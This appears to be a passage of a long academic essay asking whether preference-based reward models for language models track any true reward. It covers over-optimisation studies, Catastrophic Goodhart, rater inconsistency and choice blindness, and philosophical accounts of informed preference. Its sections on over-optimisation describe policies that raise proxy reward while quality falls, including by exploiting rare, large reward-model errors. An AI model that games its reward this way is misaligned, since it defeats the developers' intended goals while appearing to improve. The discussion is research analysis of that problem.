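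An aggregationist can reply that the advice is worse because the other person's preferences count too. A constructivist can reply that the raters would reject the flattery after better reflection, though whether such reflection could determine the true reward is a separate question. But if every such reply failed and the advice still seemed bad, goodness would have to be something more than preference.

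This kind of goodness is hard to connect to a reward model. If raters' preferences don't determine which answer is better, their ratings are evidence of goodness only to the extent that they can recognise it. We would need to know when raters recognise it, and for poems we have no answer key to check their ratings against.

Scale is also a problem, because the Bradley–Terry formula ties the unit of reward to the behaviour of raters. A lead of 0.6 just means that they choose the higher-scoring answer a certain share of the time. One goldfish poem could really be better than another without being better by any particular amount. It may not even be possible to rank every pair, since one poem can be funnier and the other more moving. A realist about goodness might therefore be right that some answers are better than others and still lack the number that the additive assumption needs for r*.

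### Policies that get worse while their scores rise

Over-optimisation is the strongest argument for realism. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI researchers trained several policies against the same reward model, some much harder than others, and asked people to compare the policies' summaries with reference summaries. A little training improved the summaries. With more training, people liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. They also saw over-optimisation when they optimised ROUGE, an automatic measure of how many words a summary shares with a reference.

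Lambert describes this in lecture slides as a recurring pattern. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes it as a growing gap between the reward model's score (the proxy) and the "true reward".

A realist can argue that if quality were only the reward model's score, a policy could not get worse as its score rose. Policies do get worse this way, so the score must have left out some part of quality that already existed.

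The argument does refute the view that the true reward is the reward model's own output. But the summaries got worse in the judgement of the people who compared them. The reward model failed to predict how people would judge summaries unlike those it had learned from, and it would have failed in the same way if those people had formed their preferences on the spot. The decline shows a gap between the model's score and some second standard, so whether it is evidence of a true reward independent of the ratings depends on what that standard is.

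### The gold reward model

The best-known measurements of over-optimisation come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The second standard was a large reward model, called the "gold" model, because collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much. The gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and recorded how the gold score changed.

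They optimised in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks one. To measure how far this moves the policy from its starting point, they used the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two policies give to the same answers. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under best-of-n sampling follows the curve

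gold score = d × (α − βd)

where α and β depend on the proxy. The score starts at zero, peaks at d = α/2β and then falls. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, values chosen here for easy arithmetic, the curve looks like this:

| Answers to choose from (n) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| about 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| about 150 | 2 | 1.00 |
| about 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |

The team chose this formula using experiments with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data led to better gold scores.

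Some errors in a proxy don't cause such a fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding the same constant to every score leaves the ranking of answers unchanged, so it can't cause a decline. Independent random noise can't cause one either, at least when quality and noise are both normally distributed. If quality and noise vary equally, answers 2 points above the mean on the proxy are, on average, 1 point above the mean in quality. Stricter selection therefore still improves quality, but only half as fast as the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers might always be better in that data, and the proxy would keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

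The weakness for the realist is that Gao and colleagues define the gold model's output as the ground truth. The gold model was trained on contractors' choices, just as ordinary reward models are. If it overrates long answers, a policy that learns to pad its answers will appear to improve. A gold model that rewarded flattery could produce the same curve, as long as the proxies copied it imperfectly. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a mismatch between the labels and what people actually intend is a further source of over-optimisation, which their experiment doesn't capture.

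Even when human ratings replace the gold model, the gold standard is still stipulated. In *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) take texts that several people have rated, use one person's ratings as the proxy and combine the other people's held-out ratings into the gold standard. They then calculate how the gold rating changes as they give more weight to texts that the proxy rates highly. They state that their gold standard is not an unobserved latent truth. Any rater's scores can serve as the imperfect proxy in one calculation and as part of the gold standard in another.

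### When the error has heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied over-optimisation mathematically. They start from the sum

U = V + X

where U is the reward that the policy is trained on, V is the true reward and X is the error. This resembles the additive assumption, except that X can be any error and need not depend on a single feature. They asked whether the usual penalty on KL divergence protects V.

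The answer depends on how rare very large errors are. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. Suppose the starting policy has heavy-tailed errors, with a 1/t³ chance of an error above t. A new policy behaves as before 99% of the time and writes answers with errors above 1,000 the other 1%. This raises its average reward by about 10 or more, and its KL divergence from the starting policy is about 0.15. Another policy writes answers with errors above a million once in 100,000 cases and otherwise behaves as before. Its average reward also rises by about 10 or more, but its KL divergence is only about 0.0003.

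A policy can therefore earn as much reward as we like by exploiting larger errors less often, while its KL divergence stays close to zero. Nearly all its answers are the same as before, so on average they are no better. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the saying that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. They add that training may not find these policies, since others also earn high rewards.

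The trick fails when the error is light-tailed. If the chance of an error above t is e^(−t), each of the two policies has a KL divergence of about 10. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error and V are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then the best policy's average V grows without limit as developers relax the penalty.

Independence is essential here. In one of their examples, V follows a standard normal distribution. Answers with V between −1 and 1 have normally distributed errors with a variance of 4, and all other answers have no error. The error averages zero at every level of quality. But the very highest total scores nearly all belong to mediocre answers with large errors, so stricter selection can't push the average V above about 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0. It works out as 1, because the best of the mediocre answers need slightly smaller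 errors to reach a given total.)

Kwa and colleagues also tried to find out which case applies in practice. They used one open reward model, Starling 7B, to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chatbot, and the scores were roughly normal and so light-tailed. Gao and colleagues had nevertheless seen quality decline. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and quality are not independent, so answers that exploit the error tend to be worse.

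These are measurements of U, and nobody can measure the tails of X without knowing V. Kwa and colleagues consider a light-tailed U a strong indication that X is light-tailed too, though they note that U could be light-tailed even if V and X were both heavy-tailed.

The theorems hold for any V that meets their conditions. If we let V be brevity, X is everything else that the reward model rewards. If we let V be U itself, the error X is zero. The theorems describe what happens to a true reward if there is one, but we have to choose V on other grounds.

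### When independent judges agree

A realist can reply that V doesn't have to be arbitrary, because people who have never met often agree that an over-optimised policy has got worse. They don't need a gold model to see that a summary repeats itself or leaves out the point of the original. Their agreement would be a strange coincidence if they weren't responding to the same thing.

There is good evidence that people often agree on what makes a summary better. In the summarisation project, one group made small edits to improve summaries. A separate group preferred the edited version to the original 84.1% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

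A fact about quality that is independent of all preferences is only one possible explanation for the judges' agreement. The judges may also share tastes, have learned the same conventions about what a summary is for, or make the same mistake, such as trusting a confident tone. The reward models in the same project, which had learned what makes a good summary from earlier human comparisons, preferred the edited summaries 79.4% and 82.8% of the time. Learning from the same kind of judgement can therefore produce almost as much agreement as there is between people.

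Agreement is also most persuasive for the worst failures, many of which involve faults that someone can check, such as invented facts, missing information or endless repetition. The realist has a strong case there, but a much weaker one when competent answers differ in style. Even the contractors who compared answers for InstructGPT often disagreed with one another.

A correction for length has to handle pairs like this, such as the 2,000- and 800-character answers in the running example. Judges who all agree that a collapsed policy writes nonsense could still disagree about those two answers, and a developer couldn't work out from what they agreed on how much to subtract for length.

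## Do raters hold a preference before they are asked?

One candidate for the true reward is an existing preference that causes the rater's rating. Many psychologists doubt that people have such preferences about unfamiliar things. They think people often form a preference while answering, partly from features of the question, so a different question could have produced a different preference. If raters do this, there is no earlier preference for a length bonus to distort.

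### Preferences that depend on the question

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed 173 students pairs of bets with almost the same average payoff. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the riskier bet had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students chose one bet from each pair. Later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. Many chose the safer bet but priced the riskier one higher, and 127 did so for every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet. No single ranking of the bets can explain both answers. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested that people who name a price start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it enough for the odds.

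Paul Slovic, Amos Tversky and Shmuel Sattath asked people to choose between two road safety programmes, one with 500 casualties a year at a cost of $55 million and the other with 570 at a cost of $12 million. About two-thirds chose the safer programme. Other participants saw the same figures without the $55 million, and filled in the cost that would make the two programmes equally attractive. Over 90% wrote a figure below $55 million, which implies that they would reject the safer programme at $55 million. The amount people would pay to avoid a casualty depended on how the researchers asked. Slovic's later review *The Construction of Preference* (1995) argued from such results that people often have no ranking to report and build one from whatever the task brings to mind.

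In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), Philip Converse concluded that on some policy questions a minority of people had firm views and everyone else answered more or less at random. Political scientists call these random answers non-attitudes. Converse used interviews in which the same Americans answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side two years later, compared with the 10 in 20 that coin tosses would produce. If people had been gradually changing their minds, their answers should have matched less well after four years than after two, but they matched about equally well.

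Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that someone with a steady opinion may read a vague question differently each time, and so answer it differently. True score theory can't settle whether people whose answers vary hold an opinion, because someone who answers by tossing a coin also has an average response.

Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec showed in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003) that consistent answers don't prove that a preference existed beforehand either. They asked 55 business students whether they would buy goods such as wine and a keyboard for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then named the most they would pay, knowing that they might really have to buy. Those with above-median numbers named prices 57% to 107% higher than the others did, yet nearly all the students priced the better of two wines above the worse one.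 Their prices were sensible relative to one another but started from an arbitrary point. (Some later experiments found a much weaker effect.)

An arbitrary starting point would do little harm to a reward model, since comparisons don't depend on the overall level of the scores. The road safety result is more worrying, because a rater who compares a thorough answer with a brief one also has to trade one good thing against another.

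### Secretly swapped choices

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how well raters keep track of their own choices. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers from a public dataset. After ten of the choices, they were shown only one answer and had to explain in writing why it was the better one. In four of these ten cases, Wu secretly showed them the answer they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it.

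Participants noticed 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants noticed none. One participant had picked an answer that linked Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. After the swap, the participant praised the other answer, in which Lucifer is a planet, as specific and accurate. Psychologists call the failure to notice such a swap "choice blindness." In the original experiment, which used photographs of faces, people noticed 13% of the swaps.

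Wu takes the result as evidence that raters construct their preferences. But a rater could have had a clear preference, forgotten which text it was for, and trusted the website. The rejected answer appeared alone, so raters couldn't compare it with the other one. The written explanations also suggest that some raters remembered more than they reported. In 69 cases (34.5%), the reasons fitted the answer the rater had originally chosen, even though the rejected one was on the screen. In 71 cases, the reasons were too vague to match to either answer, such as "Good response. I like it". Raters defended the rejected answer with reasons drawn from it in only 42 cases (21%). Even these raters may have had a preference when they chose, since people can be wrong about their reasons. Showing raters the same pairs again would have been a more direct test, which Wu leaves to future work.

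In a separate experiment, Wu tested how unreliable choices would affect reward models by reversing a random share of the labels in a dataset of about 160,000 comparisons and training two small models on it. With 10% of the labels reversed, the smaller model's accuracy on new comparisons fell by only 0.9 points, and with 30% it fell by 4.5. The average margin between chosen and rejected answers shrank much faster, so a developer who monitors only accuracy could easily miss the damage. The margin halved with about 16% of the labels reversed for the smaller model and about 33% for the larger.

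When Wu reversed half the labels, they no longer contained any information about what people preferred. A reward model trained on them was no better than chance at picking the best of up to 64 answers, as judged by a model trained on the original labels. But its scores still tended to rise with answer length (rank correlation 0.39). So a reward model can have a length bias even if its training labels contain no preference for length.

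In the swap experiment, raters missed 91% of the swaps, but that figure is not an error rate for preference data. The website had already recorded each rater's choice before the swap appeared on the next screen, so missing the swap did not corrupt a label.

Wu also tried the trick on 15 language models, most now outdated, by telling each one that it had picked the answer it had rejected. Nine almost always corrected the mistake, but their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. When Wu kept only the choice and removed the reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false report 52% of the time, up from 1.5%. So some AI raters seem to depend on matching the report against their earlier text to notice the mistake.

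### The same answer scored twice

Researchers can test whether a preference is stable by asking the same person about the same thing more than once. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for such repeats in two existing datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people chatted with language models and scored the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people scored 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100, without seeing any answers.

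Ghafouri and colleagues searched for pairs of very similar items that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They found that 19.9% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 35.7% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms were inconsistent. One person in PRISM gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

Both percentages include differences that may be reasonable. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, only 65 involved identical answers. Nearly all the others involved different answers to the same prompt, which a rater may have had good reason to score differently.

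The PluriHarms figure is based on seven pairs of prompts. In four of them, the researchers think one prompt is more harmful, for instance because it asks for more graphic cruelty to a cat. According to the paper's breakdown, about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases are ones in which the rater scored the worse prompt clearly higher, as the researchers thought they should. PluriHarms counts 78 cases, or 11.6%, as strongly inconsistent. In 47 of these, the rater's scores for two prompts with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. In the other 31 cases, the rater scored the worse prompt more than 15 points lower.

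For a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues took the 44 inconsistent cases in PRISM in which the prompt, the answer and the chatbot were all the same, and sorted them by their likely cause:

| Likely cause | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A correct explanation of whether you can bury a geocache | 89, 15 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
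| Misread or misunderstood task | 4 | A reply that merely repeats the user's question | 47, 1 |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 |

The 57% applies only to cases the researchers selected because the scores differed, and they acknowledge that this sample can't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. The sorting also depended on whether they could imagine anyone having a preference about the content. They could not imagine one for any of the 18 exchanges of pleasantries and put them all under non-attitudes, so the link they report between pleasantries and non-attitudes follows largely from their method.

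In some of the 44 cases, the rater may have scored both copies of a reply at the same time. After the opening turn, PRISM shows two answers sampled from the same chatbot, and these can be identical. A chatbot is more likely to produce the same wording twice in one turn than in two separate conversations. One reply in the sample, about "tips on better investing your money", received scores of 100 and 50. If both copies appeared in the same turn, those scores reflect how the rater used two sliders on one screen.

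An answer's slider score may also depend on the answers shown beside it. A plain greeting might get 50 next to a wittier one and 100 next to a garbled one. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that sliders take more thought than comparisons and add some noise to each person's ratings. Reward models are usually trained only on which answer scored higher, so a rater's scores can drift without changing the training data as long as the order stays the same.

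### Whose ratings were removed?

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the prompts in PluriHarms. They repeatedly drew five raters and called a prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. The verdict changed on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when they drew only from the more consistent half of the raters, and on 11 (7.3%) when they drew only from the less consistent half. The published 18.6% appears to be the sum of these two percentages. Li and colleagues deliberately filled most of the dataset with borderline prompts, on which a verdict changes most easily.

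Ghafouri and colleagues measured consistency by comparing how much a rater's scores varied among prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, with how much they varied among prompts picked at random, not by whether the rater scored the same prompt the same way twice. PluriHarms mixes mild and dangerous prompts by design, so a rater who distinguishes sharply between them can look inconsistent, while one who gives 90 to everything about self-harm looks consistent. The more consistent half gave scores about 13 points higher on average, so removing the other half may have removed a more lenient view of harm along with any noise.

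### Comparisons repeated after three days

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants chose between two answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same answer 68.0% of the time. The figure was 73.9% where they had originally called one answer much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better.

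These raters were only a little more stable than Converse's voters were after two years, even though they were judging answers to their own questions. They could also call the answers about the same, so not every change was a reversal. With only ten people, the usual rate could easily be ten points higher or lower.

Raters' scores can also disagree with their choices, as the gamblers' prices did. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected scores from 1 to 7 for single answers and choices between pairs of the same answers. For people, the two disagreed in 58% of comparisons. This figure overstates true reversals because it includes pairs in which both answers had equal scores but one won the direct choice. People's reasons sometimes shifted too, as when they scored the denser answer higher but chose the more accurate one in a direct comparison.

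The form of the question even affected which training method looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on an AI rater's choices between answers and another on its scores, then used each to select a chatbot's answers. When people evaluated the results by choosing between answers, the first reward model improved the chatbot's win rate by 11.2 points and the second by 5.3. When people gave scores, the first improved it by 4 points and the second by 5.

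### Weak preferences and undiscovered ones

A rater who chooses inconsistently may still have a preference. In economists' random utility models, the value a person places on an option is a fixed amount plus a random amount that changes each time they choose, so someone with a real but weak preference for A will sometimes choose B. The Bradley–Terry formula is consistent with this kind of model.

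Suppose raters choose their favourite 80% of the time, independently each time. Leaving ties aside, they will make the same choice twice in 68% of cases (0.8² + 0.2²), which is the figure *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports. But the figure would also be 68% if they had firm preferences about 36% of the pairs and chose at random for the rest (0.36 + 0.64/2), which is how Converse explained the voters' answers. Every label carries some information about what the rater prefers in the first case, but most labels carry none in the second.

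Distinguishing between these explanations would take four sessions, since both predict three identical choices for 52% of pairs after three. Over four sessions, raters with weak preferences would choose each option twice on about 15% of pairs, compared with 24% under the mixture of firm preferences and coin tosses.

Results from a large dataset can be reproducible without showing whether raters held a preference before they were asked. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on ad placement in chatbot answers, reports that random halves of its human data give nearly the same overall preferences, with a reliability of about 0.97. Overall percentages can be that stable even if many raters are choosing at random.

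Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth training on, but they object that some of the variation is systematic. If a change of wording moves the figure from 75% to 45%, the person's average depends on which wordings the researcher uses, and we can't use a random utility model to determine which wording reveals the fixed value.

In 1996, the economist Charles Plott offered another defense of underlying preferences, the discovered preference hypothesis. He proposed that people's first choices in an unfamiliar situation are impulsive and short-sighted, and that they find out what they want through practice, feedback and real consequences. In 1979, he and David Grether had repeated the gambling experiment with real money and extra controls, expecting the reversals to disappear, but the reversals persisted. In 1996, however, James Cox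 and Grether found that bids and choices became largely consistent when people went through the same auction several times.

Experience may have revealed existing preferences or created new ones. Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden (2003) found that people in repeated auctions moved their bids towards the previous market price, which suggests that the market partly shaped their values. Even if Plott is right that experience reveals existing preferences, ordinary preference data would mostly capture first impressions, because raters who prefer a long tutorial don't usually have to learn anything from it, and nobody tells them later whether they chose well.

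The best reply is that people do give stable answers in clear cases. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that many rating tasks with an obvious difference in quality probably draw on stable preferences. In PluriHarms, 89% of raters scored two harmless questions about the education of executives at Goldman Sachs within 15 points of each other. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) also reports stable judgements when people saw the same two answers again in reverse order, although they were judging how similar the answers were, not which was better.

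Clear cases are less help to a developer who corrects for length, because the correction matters most for close pairs. Subtracting 0.9 from a long answer's lead changes the winner only if the lead was smaller than 0.9. Raters' preferences seem to be least stable on close pairs. Bansal and colleagues also found that scores and choices disagreed more often when people saw the two answers as close in quality.

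### Experiments that supplied the reward

Some researchers who study raters' choices assume that a reward function lies behind them. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) studied how people use such a function to choose between two sequences of actions. Researchers usually assume that people add up the rewards along each sequence and compare the totals. Knox and colleagues proposed that people instead compare regret, meaning how far each sequence falls short of the best available decisions. For example, if two short drives each cost $2 in road charges but only one heads towards the destination, their totals are equal, but the other drive has higher regret.

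Participants steered a delivery van around a grid, then compared short stretches of driving. The regret model predicted their 1,812 choices better than the sum of rewards did, with an average prediction penalty of 0.57 rather than 0.62. Guessing would give 0.69.

But Knox and colleagues had taught the participants this reward function as amounts of money, such as $50 for reaching the destination and a loss of $50 for hitting a sheep. They excluded anyone who preferred hitting a sheep, reasoning that this person had misunderstood the task or wasn't paying attention. That makes sense in a study of how people apply a known goal, but it means the experiment can't show whether people have a reward function of their own.

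In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) also taught participants the reward function in every experiment. They then tried to bring people's choices closer to a chosen formula by displaying the quantity it uses, training people to calculate that quantity, or just rewording the question. All three approaches worked for at least one formula. Training on one game carried over to choices in another for the sum of rewards but not for regret, perhaps because regret is more tiring to work out.

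Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say their method changes how people express their preferences without changing the underlying reward function. They can draw this distinction because the payoffs stayed the same while people's choices changed. If a new question changes which goldfish poem a rater picks, we have no table of payoffs to check whether the preference changed or only its expression. The researchers suggest that ratings of chatbot answers are better understood as survey responses than as observations of stable preferences.

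### What bias can mean without an earlier preference

A rater who had no preference before being asked can't misreport one, so we can't say that the rater "really" preferred the shorter answer and that length distorted the report. A reward model can still be biased by failing to match raters' choices, like the one Wu trained on meaningless labels. Raters' choices can also be bad for them or for someone else.

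Bias can also mean that a choice depends on something irrelevant. Suppose raters choose answer A 70% of the time when it appears on the left and 40% when it appears on the right. Position is not part of the answer, so it gives nobody a reason to prefer A. A developer can show the pair in both orders and use the average, 55%. The average is a reasonable summary of the choices, but it doesn't mean that raters had a 55% preference before they were asked. Developers can't correct for length in the same way, because shortening an answer may remove something that readers have good reason to want.

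Raters may have general priorities before they see any answers. If a rater who values accuracy picks a confident falsehood over an accurate answer, we can call that a bias even if the rater had no opinion about those two answers beforehand.

It is less clear how closely such priorities guide ratings. Before the PRISM conversations, participants gave factuality, fluency and helpfulness average importance scores between 86 and 89 out of 100. These scores correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for choosing particular answers. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) suggests that such mismatches may come partly from poor measurement. People's stated priorities were almost unrelated to their ratings when the researchers measured an answer's qualities from features of the text, but positively related when they used other participants' impressions of the answers.

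Priorities are also too general to determine how large a length correction should be. A rater may want answers to be complete and also not to waste time, yet have no view on how much detail is worth an extra minute of reading. The rater may decide that trade-off only when asked, and decide it differently if the question changes, as with money and casualties in the road safety experiment.

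## Could corrected preferences or a fair procedure fix the true reward?

If raters don't decide how much detail is worth a minute of reading until someone asks, the true reward can't be a preference they already held. It could still be the preference they would form under better conditions, such as knowing the relevant facts, or it could be the verdict of a fair procedure. On either view, a rating can be wrong. Economists and philosophers have developed several versions of this idea.

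Suppose a rater judges two pairs of answers. In the first pair, a user has read that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and asks for confirmation. One answer compliments the user's general knowledge and agrees, and the other politely corrects the mistake. The rater has always believed this too, and picks the flattering answer. In the second pair, both answers explain why most coasts have two high tides a day. Answer A is 2,000 characters long and includes two worked examples, while answer B is 800 characters long and has none. The rater picks A.

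A fact-checker then tells the rater that nobody could see the wall from the Moon with the naked eye, that both explanations of the tides are correct, and that the longer one takes about a minute more to read. The rater withdraws the first verdict and keeps the second. We need a reason to think that an informed verdict should overrule an uninformed one, because we assume this when we say, as seems natural, that choosing the flattering answer was a bias and choosing the long one is a taste.

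### Choices based on a misunderstanding

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, the economists Bernheim and Rangel (2008) try to judge what is good for people whose choices conflict, without guessing at their true preferences. They describe a choice by its options and its "ancillary conditions". These are features of the situation, such as the order of the options, that may affect what someone chooses but shouldn't matter to a person deciding on their behalf. Roughly, one option counts as better than another if the chooser never takes the second when the first is available. If the chooser sometimes takes one and sometimes the other, neither counts as better.

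So far this doesn't settle the case of the flattering answer, which the rater chose once and rejected once. But Bernheim and Rangel also discard choices in which someone misperceived the options, for instance through inattention or a wrong forecast of the consequences. They call such choices suspect, and define a mistake as a suspect choice that is contradicted by choices that aren't suspect. Their example is an American visitor to Britain who looks left and steps into traffic coming from the right. The visitor doesn't want to be run over but misunderstands what stepping out would lead to. Similarly, the rater wrongly believed that the flattering answer was correct, so choosing it was a mistake. Choosing the long explanation was not, because the rater chose it again once informed.

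On this account, evidence that the rater had the facts wrong discredits the first verdict, and a simple test of knowledge could provide that evidence. The second verdict isn't preferred just because it came later or after more reflection. Bernheim and Rangel considered letting people decide which of their own choices should count, but rejected the idea because that decision is just another choice, which may conflict with yet another. They also don't think we can go by whichever choice is more common, since the conditions in which people choose well may be rare. For example, few raters have a fact-checker beside them.

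They also suggest testing whether a feature belongs to an option or to the act of choosing by asking if it would stay the same when somebody else made the choice. The colour of a car would stay the same, and so would the length of an answer, which reaches the user whoever picked it. An answer's position on the rater's screen and the rater's tiredness after fifty comparisons would change, so they belong to the act of choosing.

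This approach is cautious, which makes it awkward for training a reward model. If the rater prefers A in the morning and B in the afternoon, and neither choice is suspect, Bernheim and Rangel leave the two unranked. A reward model has to give each answer a number, and even equal numbers would mean that the answers are equally good. If raters only compare pairs, the rankings can also form a cycle, with A above B, B above C and C above A. Bernheim and Rangel prove that their rankings have no cycles, but the proof needs choices from larger sets. Someone offered A, B and C together has to choose one, and that one can no longer rank below either of the others.

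### A rational agent inside the rater

Many behavioural economists try to reconstruct a person's complete preference ranking. They treat inconsistent choices as errors and work out what the person would have chosen with perfect attention, information, reasoning and self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) describe and criticise this approach in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*.

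One version closely resembles the length correction for the AlpacaEval leaderboard. Suppose a doctor has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose past answers to a survey about medical risks were not very consistent. Han Bleichrodt and colleagues proposed using the survey to estimate how far the patient misjudges probabilities and exaggerates losses, removing both distortions from the fitted model, and choosing the treatment that ranks highest under the corrected model. Dubois and colleagues similarly estimated how much length affects a judge's preferences and then set that term to zero. Bleichrodt and colleagues took their idea of an undistorted chooser from a standard theory of rational choice, but no such theory implies that a rational reader gives length no weight.

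Infante and colleagues object that defenders of purification assume what they need to prove. The purified preferences must not depend on context, or they would conflict just as the original choices did. But removing reasoning errors produces such preferences only if sound reasoning always settles which option is better, and nobody has shown that it does.

Infante and colleagues ask us to imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows what cake and fruit would do for Joe's health and enjoyment. If those facts still don't determine which is better overall, SuperReasoner breaks no rule of reasoning by taking whatever is at the front. Anyone who insists that there must be a right answer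 for Joe is imagining a rational agent inside him, who has a complete set of preferences but can't act on them because of Joe's psychology. Infante and colleagues find no psychological account of how such an agent would reason.

They accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. For example, people make a mistake when confusing tariffs lead them to pay more than they need to for the same electricity, because the tariffs can be ranked by price regardless of anyone's opinion. Choosing the flattering answer about the Great Wall is a similar mistake, because that answer is false and the other is true.

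The long explanation is more like the coffee mugs in an experiment they describe. Students who had just received a mug wanted a median of $7.12 to part with it, while those who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Having owned a mug for a few minutes is a poor reason to value it twice as highly, but this doesn't tell us whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. Similarly, if a rater puts more weight on length when asked for the "more thorough" answer than when asked which they would rather read, we can't tell which weight is wrong.

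Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, argues that purification can do without an inner agent if we appeal to structural rationality, which concerns how well a person's attitudes fit together, instead of a hidden process of reasoning. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, also thinks it more plausible to treat purified preferences as the ones a person ought to have than as ones already inside them, but argues that this doesn't save the project. Rationality may require people to have precise preferences without determining which ones. In one of Thoma's examples, someone comparing a small flat that has a short commute with a large one that is close to nature but has a long commute may have no settled view of how much space is worth an hour on the train. Perhaps they ought to form one, but many different views would be equally rational.

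The same can happen in the tides example. Suppose the rater's original choices gave A a lead of 0.6. Once the facts are in, A's two examples are worth 0.5 to the rater, but the extra minute counts against A by a vague amount, anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8. A's lead is then between +0.2 and −0.3, so the bias in the original lead is between 0.4 and 0.9. This rater kept the long answer, but giving it up would have been just as rational. In Thoma's view, until someone like this decides how much the minute matters, there may be no fact about which answer serves them better. Bernheim and Rangel avoid the fallacy because they allow two options to go unranked.

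### What a fully informed rater would want

Philosophers have asked a similar question about what is good for a person. In 1986 Peter Railton proposed that a person's good is what they would want themselves to want if they had full and vivid information about their situation and made no errors of reasoning. In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), David Lewis defined valuing something as wanting to want it. He held that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, meaning after we had imagined as fully as possible what it would be like.

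Railton's roundabout wording is useful here because a rater who knew everything would already understand the tides and so would want neither explanation. We have to ask which one this rater would want their less informed self to read. The fully informed rater would recommend the correct answer to the question about the wall. For the tides, they would know how much each explanation teaches and how long it takes to read, but would still have to decide how much reading time the extra learning is worth.

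Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the whole approach is unworkable. To compare two lives, a fully informed person would have to know what each is like from the inside, but some experiences are possible only for someone who hasn't had certain others. A person who knows every way of life can't experience a sheltered one as its members do. Similarly, a rater who already understands the tides can't read an explanation of them as a beginner would. Wiping the rater's memory between readings, as Lord and Novick imagined doing to Mr Brown, wouldn't solve the problem, because somebody would still have to remember both readings to compare them, and that person would no longer be a beginner.

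Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that absorbing so much information would change a person's character, so it is unclear why the changed person's preferences should have any authority over the original person. Her objection rests on the idea that the goals by which we judge someone's life mustn't be completely alien to that person. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* attributes this idea to desire-based theories generally.

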